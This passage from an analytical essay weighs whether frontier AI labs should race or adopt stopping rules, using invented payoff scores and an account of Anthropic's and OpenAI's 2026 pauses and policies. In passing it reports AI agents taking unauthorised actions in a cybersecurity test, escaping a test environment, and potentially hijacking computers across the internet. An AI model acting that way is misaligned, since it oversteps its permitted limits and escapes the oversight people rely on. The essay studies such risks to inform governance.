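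The promise works better if the rival makes it too. If a lab broke its promise, the rival would soon join it at the frontier, and it would score about 40 instead of 55. With a late start worth 38, holding back is then better whenever *q* is above about 9 per cent. These scores are invented, but they illustrate why quick and reliable verification can help more than a general improvement in trust.

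Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern when each firm in their model is unsure whether the other will ever stop. With little trust, the firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, they will probably stop. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race forever, even if each would have stopped once it knew the other had. Faster detection can also do harm at moderate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Announcing a date for both to stop would avoid some of that waiting.

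Verification has to cover what a lab is developing as well as what it sells. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can secretly build up a lead if its rival sees its new models only at release. For some levels of danger, firms can therefore sustain a safe pace only if the delay before rivals see new models is short. Outside evaluators who work inside a lab could shorten that delay, and Amodei calls them the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable.

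This seems to conflict with the finding that close rivals cut back on safety when they know each other's capabilities. But the countries in that model choose their safety level once and can't respond to what they learn later. Firms that can keep watching each other can threaten to resume racing, which makes a secret advance less worthwhile. Publishing capabilities without any agreement could still make a close race worse.

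Governments face the same problem with longer delays. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. They can sustain the pause as long as each gains at least as much from it as it must spend on monitoring to deter the other from cheating. This gets harder over time because both countries keep adding computing power, so a cheater could catch up faster. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the paused leader, but after two years it would need less than 6. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The exact dates depend on assumed values, but the general problem would also affect closely matched labs. If the follower has as much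 computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Verification isn't enough if building is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the version of the game where owners gain 8 points from being alone at the frontier, they would need a penalty worth more than 3 points to prefer mutual restraint. Gan finds that labs would abandon a voluntary pledge to limit speed, because each would gain by accelerating again. A law can impose the penalty on every lab, including those that would never have pledged. Without a law, the most careful labs may adopt slow safety procedures while less careful ones pull ahead. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. So a lab that asks for rules while continuing to build isn't necessarily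 hypocritical.

Better arguments could also change the labs' choices. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people who think racing serves a country's or company's own interest underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. If the labs in the game agreed, they would lower the 55 for building alone, and holding back would require less trust.

None of this makes an AI system easier to align. If the world is Hard, no agreement between labs will change that, and only research can show whether it is Hard. But a rival hasn't yet made its decision, and the lab can influence it. Treating *q* as fixed hides that possibility. A lab that gives its rivals' behaviour as its reason for building should tell them what restraint it would match and what proof it would accept, and let them inspect its own work on the same terms.

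## Building with a rule for stopping

A lab can also make its restraint depend on evidence instead of on its rivals. It can do this with a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which it will slow or halt development. The build-to-steer strategy is easiest to defend when the lab promises to build now and to stop if it learns that it is in a dangerous world. The lab can then build without knowing the probability of Effort today, as long as it recognises danger in time and acts on it.

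### What the chance to stop is worth

Someone who isn't sure whether to fell an old forest can wait a year and still fell it, but can't undo the felling once it's done. If they might learn something useful during that year, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. It is larger when the decision is hard to reverse and when the decision maker expects to learn more.

Both sides can appeal to option value. A frontier lab can stop training at any time, whereas a lab that stayed out would need years and billions of dollars to catch up, so building seems to keep more choices open. But stopping doesn't undo what the lab has already done. Its rivals keep the investors they attracted while trying to beat it, and if thieves have copied one of its models, nobody can take the copies back.

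Suppose the lab chooses Lead but switches permanently to Abstain if it gets a warning. Suppose the chance of a warning is 70 per cent in Time and Hard, and 20 per cent in Easy and Effort, where the warning would be false. These chances are invented, like the scores. If a lab that switches gets Abstain's full score, the plan scores 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 51 in Time.

| Option | Easy | Effort | Time | Hard | Largest regret |
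|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 98 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Follow | 97 | 62 | 45 | 8 | 15 |
| Abstain | 95 | 45 | 60 | 10 | 25 |
| Lead with a stopping rule | 97.4 | 65 | 51 | 8.5 | 9 |

Lead with a stopping rule beats Follow, the option that most of the earlier methods favoured, in all four worlds. With the usual probabilities for Easy and Hard, its expected value is about 56.0 + 14*p*, where *p* is the probability of Effort. This is the highest expected value of the four options when *p* is between about 0.21 and 0.57. At *p* = 0.35, being able to stop adds 5.8 points to the expected value of leading throughout.

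The benefit depends on warnings being more common in the dangerous worlds. If the chance of a warning were 45 per cent in all four worlds, the plan would amount to a random choice between Lead and Abstain, and it would do worse than Follow in each of them.

### Warning, timing and obedience

The rule can fail because the warning never comes, because it comes too late, or because the lab ignores it. Time is the most important world here, since Lead scores 30 points less than Abstain there. The share of those 30 points that the rule recovers is

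chance of a warning × chance that the lab obeys × share of the loss that stopping can still recover.

To match Follow's largest regret of 15, the rule has to recover half of the 30 points, so the product of the three figures must be at least 0.5. The rule just passes if all three are 0.8, which gives 0.51, but fails if all three are 0.75, which gives 0.42.

In the example, the warning comes in 70 per cent of cases. If the lab always obeys but stops so late that it gets only 45 in Time instead of 60, the plan scores 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 45 = 40.5 there. Its largest regret is then 19.5, so Follow is better. If the lab stops in time but sometimes ignores warnings, it must obey at least about 71 per cent of them to beat Follow.

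That comparison favours Lead, because a lab that follows can have a stopping rule too. With the same warnings, Follow with a stopping rule scores 96.6, 58.6, 55.5 and 9.4, and its largest regret is 11.4. Lead with a stopping rule is still slightly better if the lab always obeys its warnings. But if both kinds of lab obey the same share of warnings, that share has to be at least about 90 per cent for Lead to keep its advantage. The follower's largest regret never goes above 15, however rarely it obeys.

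Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues of Anthropic that a lab racing to the top also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. He writes that this is a bad trade if even the most careful lab's practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei admits that the race to the top also works from second place.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of such a rule in practice. According to Williams and Freund, the company promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

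The trigger in Anthropic's pledge was sensible because it depended on whether safeguards were ready as well as on how dangerous the model was. Safeguards are more likely to be ready in Effort than in Time, so a pause should have been less likely in Effort. A test that measured only danger would probably give a warning about as often in Effort as in Time, because models are dangerous in both. If warnings came 70 per cent of the time in Effort as well, the plan would score only 52.5 there and its largest regret would be 17.5.

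Anthropic then found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its biological tests had become inconclusive, and its tests of AI research ability were becoming so too. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next research threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

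Tests can also miss a danger. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated a model.

A lab with ambiguous tests has to decide whether to stop when a result is unclear. Suppose the tests give a clear alarm 30 per cent of the time and an unclear result 60 per cent of the time in Time and Hard, compared with 5 and 55 per cent in Easy and Effort. If the lab stops only for a clear alarm, its largest regret is 21, in Time. If it also stops for unclear results, its largest regret is 15, in Effort, which is no better than Follow's. These figures are also invented, but they show how easily ambiguity can cancel the advantage of a stopping rule.

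Anthropic treated unclear test results as a reason to add safeguards. It says the burden of these ASL-3 safeguards on its operations was reasonable. A pause would be a much greater burden, so the company would have a stronger motive to interpret an unclear result as reassuring.

The timing of the tests was also a problem. Newer models appeared before Anthropic's long biology studies were finished. The original policy also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to give warning before further scaling pushed a model past a threshold. By October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that its techniques couldn't confidently predict this margin. To avoid rushed work, it also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

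Faster development makes any fixed interval between tests riskier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, models can improve about as much in six months between tests as they used to in a year.

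Nobody found out whether Anthropic would obey a warning that required a pause. The 2023 policy had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help stop that developer. The 2024 clause was broader and required only that a rival be about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would in that case try seriously to persuade the US government to act. But because several labs were so close in capability, it could probably have used the broader clause almost any time a pause would have mattered.

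Williams and Freund describe another weakness, which Anthropic gave as a reason for changing the policy. The company was responsible for judging whether it had reached a higher threshold, and reaching one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. It therefore had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. It gave three main reasons: unclear tests had weakened its public case that the risks were serious, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND found that the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and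 would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

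Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They also value the risk reports, which have to explain why the company decided to go ahead. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because deploying a model without adequate safeguards will now attract less criticism.

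This reasoning is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it weakens the case for leading. If the company was unlikely to pause, the real chance that it would obey a warning was probably well below 71 per cent, and in the worked example a lab like that should follow rather than lead. Anthropic could have changed its position in the race when it changed its promise, but it kept the strategy and removed one of the best reasons for outsiders to accept it.

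Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then. The latest version on its policy page, as updated on 26 May 2026, is 3.3, which mainly refines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but that clarification does not commit it to pausing.

### Slowing down in 2026

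Five months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, employees of several frontier labs published the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, which more than 1,300 people eventually signed. Fist and Khan report that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a more modest request than a slowdown, because they asked only for the ability to slow down and did not specify when anyone should use it.

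Over the next few weeks, two of the labs reported pausing some of their training. OpenAI's two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model had continued to act as if it were in a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

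Anthropic paused without a rule that required it, which is some evidence that it obeys warnings. But the warning in this case was an actual failure, and the company was fortunate that the model involved could not do more damage. According to Nolan, some people in the industry saw the two labs' pauses as a direct result of the petition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but said the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

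In his September essay, Amodei defended slowing down in 2026, though he had seen little point in it in 2023. He wrote that the 2023 models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, so developers would not have known how to use the extra time. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If he is right on both points, there may be only a short period in which a pause would be both useful and early enough.

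Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators by November.

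The second essay, published on 30 November, included a more expensive step. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so this time the company acted before anything went wrong.

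He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, and a six-week delay costs much less than a halt, but the rise is a reason to doubt that investors will punish a lab whenever it slows down.

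Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models' capabilities. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

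The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the voluntary wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop because slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 will not help much. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, but Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would come much closer, at 12 to 18 months. Even that total overstates the delay, because the lab could continue its research with older models while it waited.

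OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one. But they did not propose a level for the first limit, say who would check that labs kept to it, or explain what would happen if a lab didn't. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They also said that OpenAI's September training pause, after an AI agent escaped its test environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

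### Whether one lab's stop is enough

The AI Futures Project thinks a much larger slowdown is necessary. It believes that making the risk very low would take years of slower development and an international agreement, neither of which a single company can provide. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group accepts that domestic regulation could come first and lead to an agreement later. It argues that slower American progress would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on.

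The worked example supports this objection most clearly in Hard, where a stopping rule raises Lead's score from 5 to only 8.5, while the invented general halt scores 60. But one lab's stop might make a general halt more likely. Williams and Freund think a pause under the old pledge would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have led others to act. A lab that gives up a profitable lead may be more persuasive than one that never had a lead. If a leading lab's stop raised the chance of a general halt by 20 percentage points, its score after stopping in Hard would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20, instead of 10.

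People in the industry usually object that a lab that stops hands the lead to someone worse. This may be true, and the lab would also lose customers, staff and influence. In the example, a reckless successor would lower the lab's score after stopping in Time. If that score fell from 60 to below about 51, Lead with a stopping rule would have a larger regret than Follow, as it does when the lab stops too late.

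This objection also creates a problem for the lab that makes it. If stopping always gives the lead to someone worse, the lab should never stop, so it can't justify building by promising to stop. To use both arguments, it has to say when it would stop even though its rivals might continue. Amodei comes close when he writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition resembles Hard, but it wouldn't help in Time, where developers could make AI safe if they had longer.

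### What would make a rule credible

Outsiders have more reason to trust a stopping rule if it meets four conditions:

- They can observe whether the trigger has occurred.
- Someone other than the lab decides whether it has.
- The lab loses something valuable if it breaks the rule.
- The lab has to act before it takes a step that it can't reverse.

Amodei's promise to stop if he changes his mind about safe AI fails the first condition, because nobody outside Anthropic can observe what its leaders believe. OpenAI has a better rule. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a violation. However, the rule covers only individual training runs and tests, and OpenAI's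 own employees enforce it.

OpenAI also suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to track progress towards its proposed limits. A score would leave less room for argument about whether a model had passed a limit. But perplexity measures general ability rather than danger, so labs would still have to agree on the level at which people could no longer monitor a model reliably. A lab worried about Time should also have triggers based on what its rivals do. For example, it could promise to delay its next release if two competitors shortened their safety testing in response to its last one.

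Anthropic has moved a little way towards outside judgement. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Before that, Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework". The evaluators working inside the company add another check, but Amodei describes their job as verifying, reporting and assessing, which doesn't include ordering a halt. The lab will keep control of the trigger for stopping unless an outside judge has the power to declare that it has occurred.

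The main penalty for breaking a voluntary rule is damage to the lab's reputation. Anthropic lost some people's trust when it withdrew its pledge, but it kept its customers and later completed the largest initial public offering on record. A lab could add a financial penalty by signing a contract to forfeit a large sum if it continued after a warning. It could also make its escape clause harder to use. AiNews reports that OpenAI promises that if it relaxes its requirements because of a rival, it will first confirm that the risks have really changed, disclose the decision, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

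A law could impose a heavier penalty and would restrain rivals that might otherwise take the lead. Amodei wants legislation that would block labs from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This would impose a stopping rule on every lab in the country, including those that would never adopt one voluntarily.

The January delay is well timed because nobody can take back stolen weights, and Anthropic is improving its security before the new model's weights exist. The 14-day wait also comes before the step that worries Amodei, in which a new model helps to build its successor. But the irreversible step described in Time may be an ordinary product launch that makes rivals hurry, long before any model is dangerous enough to fail a test. A rule that applied only to dangerous models would then take effect after the lab had done much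 of the damage.
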